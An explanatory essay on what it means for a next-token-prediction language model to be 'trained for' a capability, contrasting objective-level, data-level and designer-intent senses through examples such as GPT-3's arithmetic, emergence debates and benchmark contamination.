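# What "not explicitly trained" means for a model trained to predict the next token

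## Next-token prediction and three meanings of "trained for"

A language model is a computer system that takes some text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Large ones, such as GPT, Claude and Llama, are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These numbers start out random and get their final values from training on enormous amounts of text. Researchers and journalists often say that such models can do things nobody trained them to do, such as arithmetic, analogies and legal reasoning. But "trained to do" has no settled meaning for a system whose first and longest training consists of predicting the next word, so the same claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

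### One training step

Strictly, the models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. In their illustration of prediction, a model given the opening "So long and thanks for" assigns the next token a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

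Training repeats one small step across all the training text. The model receives the text up to some point and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The training program works out which way to move each weight to make the token that actually came next more probable, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. In practice, it does this for a large batch of positions at a time. At the following position, the model again receives the real text, whatever it predicted before. As Jurafsky and Martin put it, the sequence of words "is its own supervision", so nobody has to mark the model's answers.

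The number that training pushes down is the loss. At a single position it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the training loss is the average over all T positions:

loss = (1/T) × Σ −ln p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

A lower loss is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.1, the loss on that token is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3 nats. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls by about 1.6 nats, to −ln 0.5, or about 0.7. (The drop is ln 5 because the right token has become five times as probable; a drop of exactly one nat means the probability has been multiplied by about 2.7.) The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. A false statement therefore gets the same loss as a true one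 if the two were equally predictable from what came before, and predicting a correct sum lowers the loss only because that sum came next.

A person uses a trained model by giving it a piece of text, called the prompt. A program picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. If the prompt is a question, the added text tends to be an answer, because answers tend to follow questions in the training text.

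### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is next-token prediction on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the pretrained model into something people can use. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text is a collection of instructions with good responses. In preference alignment, people pick the better of two responses, and training moves the model towards responses like the ones they picked. Many developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts the problems, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of attempts that passed the check.

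Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. One example is Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 with all its training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter version at 5.93 trillion tokens and the post-training at 45 billion, less than one per cent as much. The difference in training time is smaller. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days to train before post-training and about 9 days to post-train, though the 9 days include repeated runs to find good settings.

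The line between the two stages has also blurred. Developers now often add midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than the first and longer than the second, with a larger share of code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. Olmo 3 had a midtraining phase of 100 billion tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues curated the text to improve the model's performance in code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. So developers can choose text to build particular skills even while the model is trained only to predict the next token.

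### What supervised learning kept together

For a long time, most work on neural networks used supervised learning. A person picked a task, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a cat, then gathered examples and labelled each with the right answer. Training adjusted the network until its outputs matched the labels. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Wei and Bommasani, Stanford HAI, 2022) describes much of the previous two decades of research this way. The labels were expensive. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that even a pretrained language model usually needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each new task.

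The cat detector was trained to detect cats under all three meanings of "trained for". Its developers wanted it to detect cats, the labelled photographs are examples of detecting cats, and the loss falls as the network gets better at detecting cats.

With next-token prediction, a model can be trained for a task in one of these senses but not another. Developers choose the text and how to score predictions. The text contains the tasks, but they are unlabelled and mostly no one has listed them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains to lay readers that programmers specify the general algorithm by which the network learns, but not how it should produce a given result. Programmers find out what a new model can do by testing it.

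The best-known case is GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Brown and colleagues built at OpenAI. It could take on a new task from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights. Given a description of the task, or several worked examples followed by an unfinished one, it would often complete the task correctly. This is called in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the prompt contains several examples. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) called in-context learning an emergent property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

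That description is puzzling given how the training step works. The training text might include a vocabulary list, with English words on the left and French ones on the right. A model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines will give higher probabilities to the tokens in the later lines, so its loss on that page will be lower. Every such page pushes the weights towards picking up patterns from context. Brown and colleagues illustrate pretraining with passages that repeat the same small task several times. In one sense, then, pretraining rewarded in-context learning from the start. But GPT-3 had no separate training in following worked examples, which is presumably what "specifically" was meant to convey.

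### Three senses

In the *objective-level sense*, a behaviour is trained for if it lowers the training loss. This means that, of two models that differ only in whether they have the behaviour, the one with it gives higher probabilities, on average, to the tokens that really came next. Intentions and labels don't matter. People who favour this reading hold that the single objective contains a vast number of tasks, so almost any capability that leaves traces in text qualifies.

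In the *data-level sense*, a behaviour is trained for if the training data contains examples of it, or evidence close enough to teach it. Deciding what counts as close enough is difficult. A model that solves a new sum after reading thousands of solved ones has plainly had the relevant evidence. It is less clear whether a model has had it after reading only a prose explanation of how to carry a digit.

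In the *designer-intent sense*, a behaviour is trained for if the developers chose the data, the objective or the rewards to produce it. This is probably closest to the everyday meaning, as in training for a marathon, and it can differ sharply from the other two senses. Jurafsky and Martin describe a model that is repeatedly trained on sentences such as "The professor said that he" and learns to associate professors with men. The association is common in the data and lowers the loss, even if no developer wanted the model to learn it.

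Writers move between these senses without notice. The Stanford HAI article says that language models can perform new tasks "not explicitly included in their training data", which is a claim about data. Its example, in the next sentence, is that GPT-3 could multiply two-digit numbers although it was "not explicitly trained to do so", which could be a claim in any of the three senses. (It is also a generous description of the ability. Brown and colleagues measured 29.2% accuracy on two-digit multiplication, with worked examples in the prompt.)

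### Three-digit addition

Addition makes a better example, because GPT-3 was fairly good at it and its developers checked whether it had memorized the answers. The model was trained on 300 billion tokens and had no post-training. About 60% of the training mix was filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest was other web pages, books and Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues tested the model on 2,000 random three-digit additions, giving it a set of worked examples first. It got 80.2% of them right, compared with all of the two-digit sums and about a quarter of the four-digit ones.

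Did anyone, or anything, train GPT-3 to add three-digit numbers?

The training objective rewarded correct addition wherever a sum appeared. Suppose a web page has "347 + 286 =" followed by the answer, which for simplicity is a single token. A model that can predict only that a number comes next, and spreads its probability evenly over a thousand candidates, has a loss of about 6.9 nats at that position. A model that can add, and gives 633 a probability of 0.9, has a loss of about 0.1 nats. How much this large reduction at one position lowers the average loss depends on how often sums appear, which cannot be very often in ordinary web text.

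To see whether the model had simply memorised its answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 test problems, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17. The search would have missed the same numbers in a column of accounts or a table, so 17 is a lower bound, but it is hard to believe that memorisation explains some 1,600 correct answers. When the model was wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than a failure to recall an answer. Still, the training text surely contained other sums that the model could learn from, and whether they make three-digit addition "trained for" in the data-level sense depends on what counts as "close enough".

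The designers of GPT-3, released in 2020, don't seem to have set out to teach it to add. They selected text for quality and variety, and arithmetic was one of the tests they used to see how the model handled tasks that its training set was unlikely to contain directly. Olmo 3's developers, however, did choose text to improve mathematics, so anyone who says that a current model's developers weren't aiming for arithmetic would need to know what it was trained on.

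### Two claims in one phrase

"Neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise" contains two claims, one about how a behaviour came about and one about what people expected beforehand, and either can be true without the other. A team might add mathematical text to the training mix and be astonished by how much the model learns from it. It could also correctly predict an ability from the performance of smaller models without having selected any data for that ability.

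GPT-3's in-context learning is a doubtful example of a surprising ability. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that the ability would grow strongly with model size, and they built GPT-3 to test that hypothesis. Bommasani and colleagues may have had the wider field in mind, where the result surprised many. Popular accounts tend to merge the two claims completely. CSET quotes a *60 Minutes* voiceover about AI systems "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", and points out that no scientific definition of emergence has ever included models teaching themselves.

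Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, include "emergent properties" among five common claims about language models that they think need more caveats than they usually get. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find two main uses of "emergence" in the literature on these models. Some researchers mean an ability that appears abruptly as models grow. Others mean an ability that the models were not explicitly trained for, which raises the question of what "trained for" means. Three-digit addition has served as an example of both. Accuracy went from 1% in a model with 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Whether such a rise is smooth or sudden, it doesn't show whether the objective rewarded addition, the data contained it, or anyone intended the model to learn it.

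## The case that the objective trains every capability

According to the objective-level view, what was true of addition is true of every skill that helps predict some stretch of text. The classic version of the argument is in the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor.

### A labelled task inside a text

A general system needs to know the task as well as the input, because it might be asked to translate, summarise or correct the same English sentence. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, therefore says that such a system has to learn p(output | input, task), the probability of an output given both the input and the task. Language can express the task, input and output in one string. For example, a translation exercise can be written as the instruction "translate to french", followed by an English text and then the same text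 in French.

Supervised learning on that string would score the model only on the French words. Next-token prediction scores those words the same way, and also scores everything before them. The supervised objective is therefore the full objective "only evaluated on a subset of the sequence", as Radford and colleagues put it. They conclude that a model with the lowest possible loss on the whole string also has the lowest possible loss on the French words.

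Training lowers an average loss, but at the minimum a model doesn't have to do worse on one subject to do better on another. School marks are different, because the pupil with the best average isn't necessarily the best at French. Splitting the loss into two parts shows why there is no such trade-off at the minimum.

### Why the minimum leaves nothing out

Call the text so far a context, c. Let p(c) be the probability that c occurs in the training distribution, p(x|c) the true probability that token x comes next, and q(x|c) the probability that the model gives to x. The expected loss is the average of −ln q over contexts and over the tokens that follow them:

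loss = Σ_c p(c) × Σ_x p(x|c) × [−ln q(x|c)]

Since −ln q equals −ln p + ln(p/q), the inner sum splits into two parts:

loss = Σ_c p(c) × [H(c) + KL(c)]

H(c) = −Σ_x p(x|c) ln p(x|c)

KL(c) = Σ_x p(x|c) ln [p(x|c) / q(x|c)]

H(c) is the entropy of the true continuation, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. It doesn't depend on the model. KL(c) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth, the extra loss the model incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones.

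Suppose that after "The capital of Norway is", writers continue with "Oslo" 80% of the time and "also" (as in "also its largest city") 20% of the time. The entropy is about 0.50 nats, which is the lowest average loss any model can reach. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of about 0.69 nats. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the divergence between the writers' distribution and the model's.

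The divergence is never negative. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Putting q/p in place of z gives

−KL(c) = Σ_x p(x|c) ln [q(x|c) / p(x|c)] ≤ Σ_x [q(x|c) − p(x|c)] ≤ 0

where the sums run over the tokens that can actually follow c. So the divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones exactly, and positive otherwise.

The formula doesn't tie the model's probabilities in one context to its probabilities in another. If the model is free to get every context right, the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero in every context with p(c) above zero. Contexts with p(c) = 0 don't affect the loss. The supervised loss for French answers is the same sum, up to a constant factor, over only the contexts in which the next token belongs to a French answer. A model that minimizes the full loss already has zero divergence in those contexts,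 so no model can do better on the supervised loss. This holds even if the supervised exercises come in different proportions from those on the web, because zero divergence is best under any weighting.

Unlike the ideal model in the proof, the pupil has limited time, and an hour spent on French isn't spent on chemistry. The result also doesn't hold in reverse, since a perfect translator into French could be hopeless at predicting the English half of the page.

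### What the proof takes for granted

The model must be able to fit every context at once, and training must reach the minimum loss. The contexts that pose the task must occur in the training distribution. The answers in the text must also be correct, because a perfect predictor reproduces what people wrote, including their mistakes.

Radford and colleagues called the setting "slightly toy" and wrote that the problem becomes whether training can reach the minimum in practice. In their preliminary experiments, large enough language models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. Even the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, underfitted its 40 gigabytes of web text, meaning that its predictions could still improve even on the text it was trained on.

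Web pages show people performing tasks in passing, without neat instructions. For example, someone being interviewed remarks that "perfume" sounds somewhat better in French and then gives the French word. Radford and colleagues summed up the objective-level view when they speculated that a large enough model would learn to recognise and perform such tasks "in order to better predict" the text that contains them.

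### Ten billion tasks in one average

Jason Wei, who co-wrote the Stanford HAI article on emergent abilities, describes pretraining by next-word prediction on a large body of text as "massively multi-task learning" in *Some intuitions about large language models*. A model that ranks "Copenhagen" above "London" after "The capital of Denmark is" has learned some geography. One that ranks "good" above "bad" after "I was laughing the entire time, the movie was" has learned to recognise sentiment. A slide from Wei's 2024 talk, *Intuitions on language models*, uses the sentence "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to", where "drink" and "study" are both plausible next words and "aardvark" isn't.

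Predicting a single token can take a lot of work. One of Wei's examples is a multiple-choice question that asks for the square of ((8−2)×3+4)³/8. The next token is only a letter, but unless the model has seen the question before, it needs six operations to find that the answer is 1,771,561 and the letter is C. Other tokens involve tasks that no one would test for, such as deciding whether a comma comes next.

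Wei writes the overall loss as a weighted average of the losses on all these tasks, each with an illustrative weight of about 10⁻¹⁰. Equal weights of that size would imply ten billion tasks. The tasks improve at different rates. When the overall loss falls from 4 to 3, grammar may already be as good as it will get while mathematics improves a lot.

Recent measurements support the idea that a model gains separate abilities in sequence while its loss falls smoothly. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters at intervals during pretraining, using 91 small tasks. Of these, 38 chained simpler tasks together, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. The models learned copying first, then simple string operations, extracting facts and working out what a pronoun refers to, then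 logic and simple world knowledge. They learned multi-step arithmetic late. The order was much the same from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders), although the models came from four families trained on different data. The models mostly learned the chained tasks after their components.

That is roughly what one would expect if the objective trained these skills and models first learned the ones that were simplest or reduced the loss most. But the agreement depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues found it when they recorded when a model first passed a fixed accuracy, but not when they recorded when it reached a given fraction of its own best score. They also point out that the loss alone doesn't show which skills a model has learned.

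### The last fractions of the loss

The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the most ambitious version of this view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after the release of GPT-3. Branwen follows an imaginary model through training, measuring its loss in bits per character (a bit is about 0.69 nats). The loss is 8 bits before the model has learned anything. It falls to about 5 as the model learns which letters and spaces are common, to 3 or 4 as it learns words and punctuation, and to a little under 3 as it learns which words go together. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

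After that, the gains get smaller and the skills behind them get harder. Branwen compares "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things" with the same sentence using "she". Any reader notices the difference, but a model that guesses the pronoun at random loses only one bit compared with a model that always gets it right. Branwen's full sentence has 73 characters, so the gain is less than 0.02 bits per character. The gain from remembering ten sentences later that a character has died is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 better than the models of the time, and argues that the gap contains everything the models still got wrong, including causality, common sense and other people's motives. A model that has already learned the easy regularities can therefore lower its loss further only through understanding.

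Branwen calls this argument "logically impeccable" but writes that it had always felt like a magic trick, and also gives reasons to doubt it. Even if a low enough loss requires understanding, training might need more text than exists to reach it, or a model might go on storing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3, which kept improving as predicted, changed Branwen's mind.

The human benchmark is the weakest part of the argument. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each token in passages of web text before seeing it. They were right 29% of the time, against 56% for GPT-3. A model with 125 million parameters beat all of them. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored only 26% to 32%. A second experiment, which estimated the probabilities people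 would give to different tokens, also found that people did worse than small models. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so people may have done worse partly because they were unfamiliar with tokens.

Nobody would trust the 125-million-parameter model to reason better than the people it beat. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models' advantage may come from storing more general knowledge than people do, and notes that good predictors could still be poor at planning. A model can evidently make up for weak reasoning by knowing very well which names and phrases are common, so matching the human average doesn't show that it understands what people understand. Branwen sets a stricter condition at one point, that the model predict as well as a person on every string. The experiment doesn't address that condition,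 or the more modest claim that some of the remaining loss can be removed only by reasoning.

### From a lower loss to more skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a theorem. They start from the same split of the loss into entropy and divergence, and call the divergence "excess entropy". They then ask why models change so much when ten times as much data lowers the loss only slightly.

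Their answer is that most of the loss is entropy, which no model can remove. They use a scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Arora and Goyal interpret the 1.61 as the entropy of language. Going from 100 billion to a trillion tokens cuts the last term from about 0.34 to 0.18. This changes the total loss only modestly but removes nearly half of the part that more data can reduce.

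They illustrate that part with a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader asked who feared violence has no doubt that it was the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it excess. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that can't resolve them will have excess entropy throughout the text it predicts, and training can't remove most of that excess without improving the model's ability to resolve them.

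Turning the example into a theorem requires strong assumptions. Arora and Goyal assume that text comes in pieces of between a paragraph and a few pages, and that understanding each piece takes k skills drawn at random from a large set. They assume that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding, and that a model's average loss on the questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess entropy. They also assume the scaling law holds. They define competence at a skill as the model's success rate on questions about pieces that require it.

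Suppose a model makes mistakes on a fraction θ of the pieces. If θ is low, the theorem rules out the model being hopeless at most skills. Each piece it gets wrong involves k randomly chosen skills, so a small set of bad pieces can't contain most of the pieces for very many skills. Wherever the mistakes fall, at least a fraction 1 − α of skills have at most a fraction βθ of their pieces among the bad ones, for any α and β that satisfy a certain inequality. For example, the guarantee might be that at least 80% of skills go wrong in at most 16% of their pieces. The guarantee gets stronger as θ falls and as k rises.

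More surprisingly, the guarantee extends to combinations of skills. If the pieces of text are joined in pairs, each double piece has two chances to contain a mistake, so the error rate roughly doubles. A bigger model with half the excess entropy brings the rate back to its original level. Since each double piece involves k random *pairs* of skills, the bigger model has the same guarantee for pairs as the smaller one had for single skills. Under the scaling law, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess entropy. One tenfold increase therefore extends the guarantee to pairs, a second to groups of four and a third to groups of eight.

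Arora and Goyal imagine a model that is good at each of 10,000 skills individually after training on 10 billion tokens, about the amount used for models like GPT-2. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at most groups of eight skills. But there are around 10³² such groups, so almost none of them would have come up in training.

This is the objective-level view's best answer to anyone who thinks that a model can only do what its data demonstrates, but it stretches the view's own definition. A combination of skills that never occurred in the training text can't have lowered the training loss. It counts as trained for only if the definition uses the loss on the whole distribution the text came from, where any of these combinations could have appeared. That extension seems reasonable, since developers want low loss on new text of the same kind anyway, but it depends on the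 assumption that skills combine at random. Arora and Goyal say that many skills and combinations may not get learned, and that their guarantees cover only text drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

### Whether the writers set a ceiling

Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, argues that learning to predict text can, alone, give a model about the same abilities as the people who wrote the text. Predicting words accurately requires understanding what came before, and understanding requires cognitive skills, so models acquire those skills indirectly. To predict what a character in a story will say next, for example, a model has to work out what the character wants and knows about earlier events. Nolfi compares this with evolution, in which walking and flying arose because they helped organisms reproduce, and with groups of robots that learned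 to communicate although experimenters selected them only for foraging.

Nolfi calls such skills side effects, though on this account they arose because they lowered the loss. Nolfi thinks a skill is less likely to develop the more indirectly it is connected with prediction, and credits the success of language models to vast amounts of data, the relative predictability of written language, and a prediction error that reliably reflects a model's abilities. The last claim looks too strong given the guessing experiments, in which small models predicted text better than people did, even though people surely understood it better.

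Nolfi argues that the source of the training text limits the kinds of abilities a language model acquires. Human minds produce language, so human abilities are enough to understand it, and a model trained to predict it doesn't need abilities unknown to humans. Nolfi contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies that no human player knew. A language model might still outperform any individual by combining the skills of many people or by remembering every part of a long text.

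*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can require abilities that weren't needed to write it. A web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The writer only has to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model reading the page sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows. If the primes have three digits and the smaller always comes first, the product determines both factors and their order, so the entropy of what follows is zero. A model that can't factor and spreads its probability evenly over all 143 three-digit primes has a loss of about 5 nats on the first factor (treating the prime as one token), while a model that can factor has a loss of zero. With much larger primes the entropy is still zero, but no known method on an ordinary computer would find the factors in a reasonable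 time.

Ordinary text has milder versions of the same asymmetry. A scientist writes the results section of a paper after seeing the results, but a model has to predict them from the methods. An author may work for days on a paragraph that the model has to predict token by token, with a fixed amount of computation for each. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake someone will make takes detailed knowledge of that person.

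Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Several commenters on the post objected that being human isn't a task with a fixed pass mark, and that people could also predict better, or pursue their goals better, than they do. Some of these critics accept the narrower claim that the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, which is hard to dispute. The guessing game is direct evidence for this claim, since models that already predicted far better than people could still reduce their loss a lot.

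The disagreement with Nolfi is partly about the word "understand". Nolfi may well be right that human abilities are enough to understand what people write, but the factoring example shows that understanding a page isn't always enough to predict it. Yudkowsky therefore has the stronger argument about what the objective rewards. Nolfi could still be right about what models learn in practice, because a skill may never develop if it helps predict almost no pages or is too hard to find by small adjustments to the weights. Even so, the ceiling would apply only to pretraining, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is the kind of trial and error that Nolfi contrasts with language modelling.

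### The arithmetic of a rare skill

One objection is that most skills hardly affect the loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 4,000 and lowers the loss on that token by 1 nat. The average loss then falls by 0.00025 nats. If the average loss is about 2.5 nats, that is a change of one part in 10,000, which is too small to notice on the loss curve.

Training adjusts the weights according to the loss at each position, and in 10 billion tokens the skill comes up 2.5 million times. Each time, the model could reduce its loss by a nat, and the adjustment favours whatever helps it do so. If training on the other 3,999 tokens in every 4,000 had no effect on the skill, its small contribution to the average loss wouldn't matter at all.

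In practice, they interfere. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by planting invented tasks in ordinary pretraining text. One task was to learn a hidden ordering of 100 randomly chosen tokens and say how two of them compared. The other was modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. The researchers kept half of the possible problems out of training so that they could tell learning from memorisation. They varied how often the tasks appeared, from about a thousand examples per batch of training text to one every ten batches, and trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters.

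The larger models learned much rarer tasks than the smaller ones did. The small models learned something from each example, but updates from ordinary text overwrote this learning before the next example arrived. Even when the total number of examples stayed the same, a model given a hundred examples every hundred batches learned the comparison task less well than one given a single example in every batch.

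In the simplified mathematical model that Huang and colleagues use to explain this, a network keeps features in order of their usefulness, which is how often a task occurs multiplied by how much of the task the feature accounts for. This is the same kind of product as 1/4,000 times 1 nat, so the tiny average matters because it determines a skill's priority for the network's limited capacity. A large model has capacity for low-priority skills, but a small one may run out before it gets to a skill worth 0.00025 nats, even after millions of examples.

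### What the view gives up

The objective-level view explains how a single measure of error could produce grammar, geography and arithmetic together. It also guides research. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should start from the problem models were trained to solve, predicting the next word of internet text, and use the pressures it creates to predict where models will succeed and fail. On this approach, the objective trains skills to different degrees, depending on whether a skill lowers the loss by a nat at one token in a hundred or one in a billion.

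If every capability that lowers the loss counts as trained for, very little is ruled out. Translation, legal reasoning, chess notation, flattery and knowing what students do at weekends all count. It is hard to think of anything people would want from a language model that has left no trace in trillions of words of text. Shlegeris and colleagues write that language models are "not explicitly trained to perform well at natural language tasks". By this test, their statement is false unless "explicitly" adds a further condition, even though it sounds like common sense. Nearly every other claim that a useful capability was not trained for is false by the same test.

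Even Wei, who describes pretraining as learning a vast number of tasks, says in the same post that emergent abilities are "not explicitly specified by the trainer". The two statements are compatible only because the second is about what the developers specified, not about what lowers the loss.

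## The case that only the training data can settle it

The data-level view is appealing because it makes "not trained for" a testable claim. A training set is a fixed body of text, so someone could check whether it contains sums without working out what lowers the loss or asking developers what they intended. Rogers and Luccioni argue for this approach, and complain that researchers call abilities emergent without having checked the training data.

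### Four uses of one term

Rogers and Luccioni find at least four uses of "emergent properties" in research on language models:

1. a property that a model has although nobody explicitly trained it for that property, such as GPT-3's few-shot learning;
2. a property that a model learned from its pretraining data, which is nearly the opposite;
3. a property that larger models have and smaller ones lack;
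4. a property that appears suddenly, at a model size that nobody could predict.

They quickly dismiss the last three. Successful training should produce properties learned from data, so "learned properties" would be a better name. A difference between large and small models shows little if the training text resembled the test, because the larger model has more capacity to learn from that text. They cite Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that a sudden jump can come from the way a test is scored. They add that developers build too few sizes of model to tell whether the jump is real, and that sizes between the usual 13, 70 and 150-odd billion parameters would probably show gradual improvement.

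They then split the first use in two. Under their Definition 3.5, a property is emergent if the model was never trained on data for it. Under Definition 3.6, it is emergent as long as the developers were unaware of it, even if they had trained the model for it. Only Definition 3.5 is about the data, and it matters most in practice, since Rogers (2024) reports from informal polls that "not backed by training data" is the most common sense of the term and has the least evidence behind it.

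### Proving a negative

Showing that a capability is emergent under Definition 3.5 requires showing that the training data contained no evidence the model could have based its answers on. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model whose developer keeps the data secret. Even for models whose data anyone can download, Rogers and Luccioni call a claim of emergence a hypothesis, "if not wishful thinking". Researchers could easily search the data for an exact phrase, but they had no method for relating an output to the amount and kinds of evidence in the training text. Rogers likewise concludes in *A sanity check on emergent properties* that researchers haven't established that any such properties exist and don't yet know how to do so.

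This argument is about the burden of proof, and it leaves open that some model has gone far beyond its data. Rogers and Luccioni think that until someone demonstrates this, learning from the data is the better explanation of a high score. They cite some evidence for their view. For instance, GPT-4 and ChatGPT did better on older benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) than on newly released ones, and McCoy and colleagues found that models do better when the right answer is a likely string of words on the web. These findings show that familiar material helps. But a model could benefit from familiar material and still manage some things that are quite unfamiliar, so the findings don't show how far a model can go without it.

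Rogers and Luccioni argue that writing new questions may not solve the problem. Even if nobody had written a question when the developers collected their text, the model may have seen something so similar that the question hardly counts as new. This happens even in small datasets. Rogers and Luccioni cite a finding that about 30% of the test questions in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets. OpenAI's models may also have learned from text that was never on the public web. Thousands of researchers had sent the company their trickiest test cases by using its models, and until spring 2023 it didn't exclude such material from training by default.

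The example they find most striking is a 2023 study that tested GPT-4 on newly written problems and credited it with "a very advanced theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want. At least two later studies concluded the opposite. The disagreement is a good reason to be careful with results from a handful of new questions, but it doesn't show that similar problems were in GPT-4's training data.

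More recent work supports the general point better. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training items that match a test question in content but not in wording. Standard checks compare wording, so they miss these items. The researchers searched for them in all of Olmo 3's post-training data using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They also trained models further on items of this kind. Scores rose even on held-back questions from the same benchmark, though not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, the rise was similar to or larger than what exact copies of test questions would produce. Training on texts that were similar but not equivalent to test questions had no such effect.

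Extra training on some questions from a benchmark can improve a model's performance on another question from it, even if the training didn't include that question in any wording. Anyone who says that the data did or didn't contain a task therefore has to decide how similar the training material must be to the task to count.

### A ladder from the test item down

Addition shows how many answers there are. Suppose the test item is "What is 347 plus 286?" The training text could bear on it in at least five ways, from the closest to the most distant:

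| Rung | What the training text contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | The test problem with its answer | "347 + 286 = 633" |
| Same task | Other three-digit sums in the same style | "512 + 194 = 706" |
| Another format | Three-digit sums in some other form | An invoice for 512 and 194, with a total of 706 |
| Component skills | Parts of a method for adding | "7 + 6 = 13", or an explanation of how to carry |
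| Usefulness only | Text that is easier to predict for a reader who can add | A shopper with $600 picks out a coat for $347 and boots for $286, then puts the boots back |

The story about the shopper doesn't give a total, but a reader who can add knows that the two items together cost more than $600, and so has a reason to expect the shopper to put something back. A model that can add would give the end of the story a slightly higher probability than one that can't.

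The ladder simplifies a little, since a training example can be close to a test item in content but not in form, or the reverse. A word problem about 347 marbles and 286 more has the test item's numbers but another task's format, much like the items that Spiesberger and colleagues looked for. But the ladder is detailed enough to show where people disagree. Someone who says that GPT-3 was never trained to add may mean that it hadn't seen the test problems, which is nearly true, or that it hadn't seen any addition, which is certainly false.

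### Which rungs GPT-3's training text reached

Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the same additions they used in their test. They found 17 of the 2,000, so almost none of the test items appeared in that text.

The search that found almost none of the test problems in the training text also implies that the model had met thousands of other problems of the same kind. The two numbers in each test problem were drawn at random from 0 to 999, so there are a million possible problems. If 17 in 2,000 of them occur in the training text, then about 8,500 of the million do, or somewhere between 5,000 and 14,000 once we allow for sampling error. These figures count only problems written with a plus and an equals sign or with the word "plus", so the full number could be higher.

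Most of the 17 matches could have been easy sums like 20 + 30, since about one in a hundred random problems has both numbers below 100, or about 20 of the 2,000. The search for the word "plus" would also have counted problems with no answer after them. The training text surely held real three-digit sums with answers, but we can't tell from the search how many.

Subtraction makes the results harder to explain by counting examples. Brown and colleagues found only 2 of their 2,000 three-digit subtractions in the training text, which suggests it contains about 1,000 of the million possible problems. Yet GPT-3 got 94.2% of the subtractions right, compared with 80.2% of the additions. People may write subtractions in more ways than the search covered, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a model that relied mainly on problems in those exact forms would probably be worse at subtraction than at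 addition.

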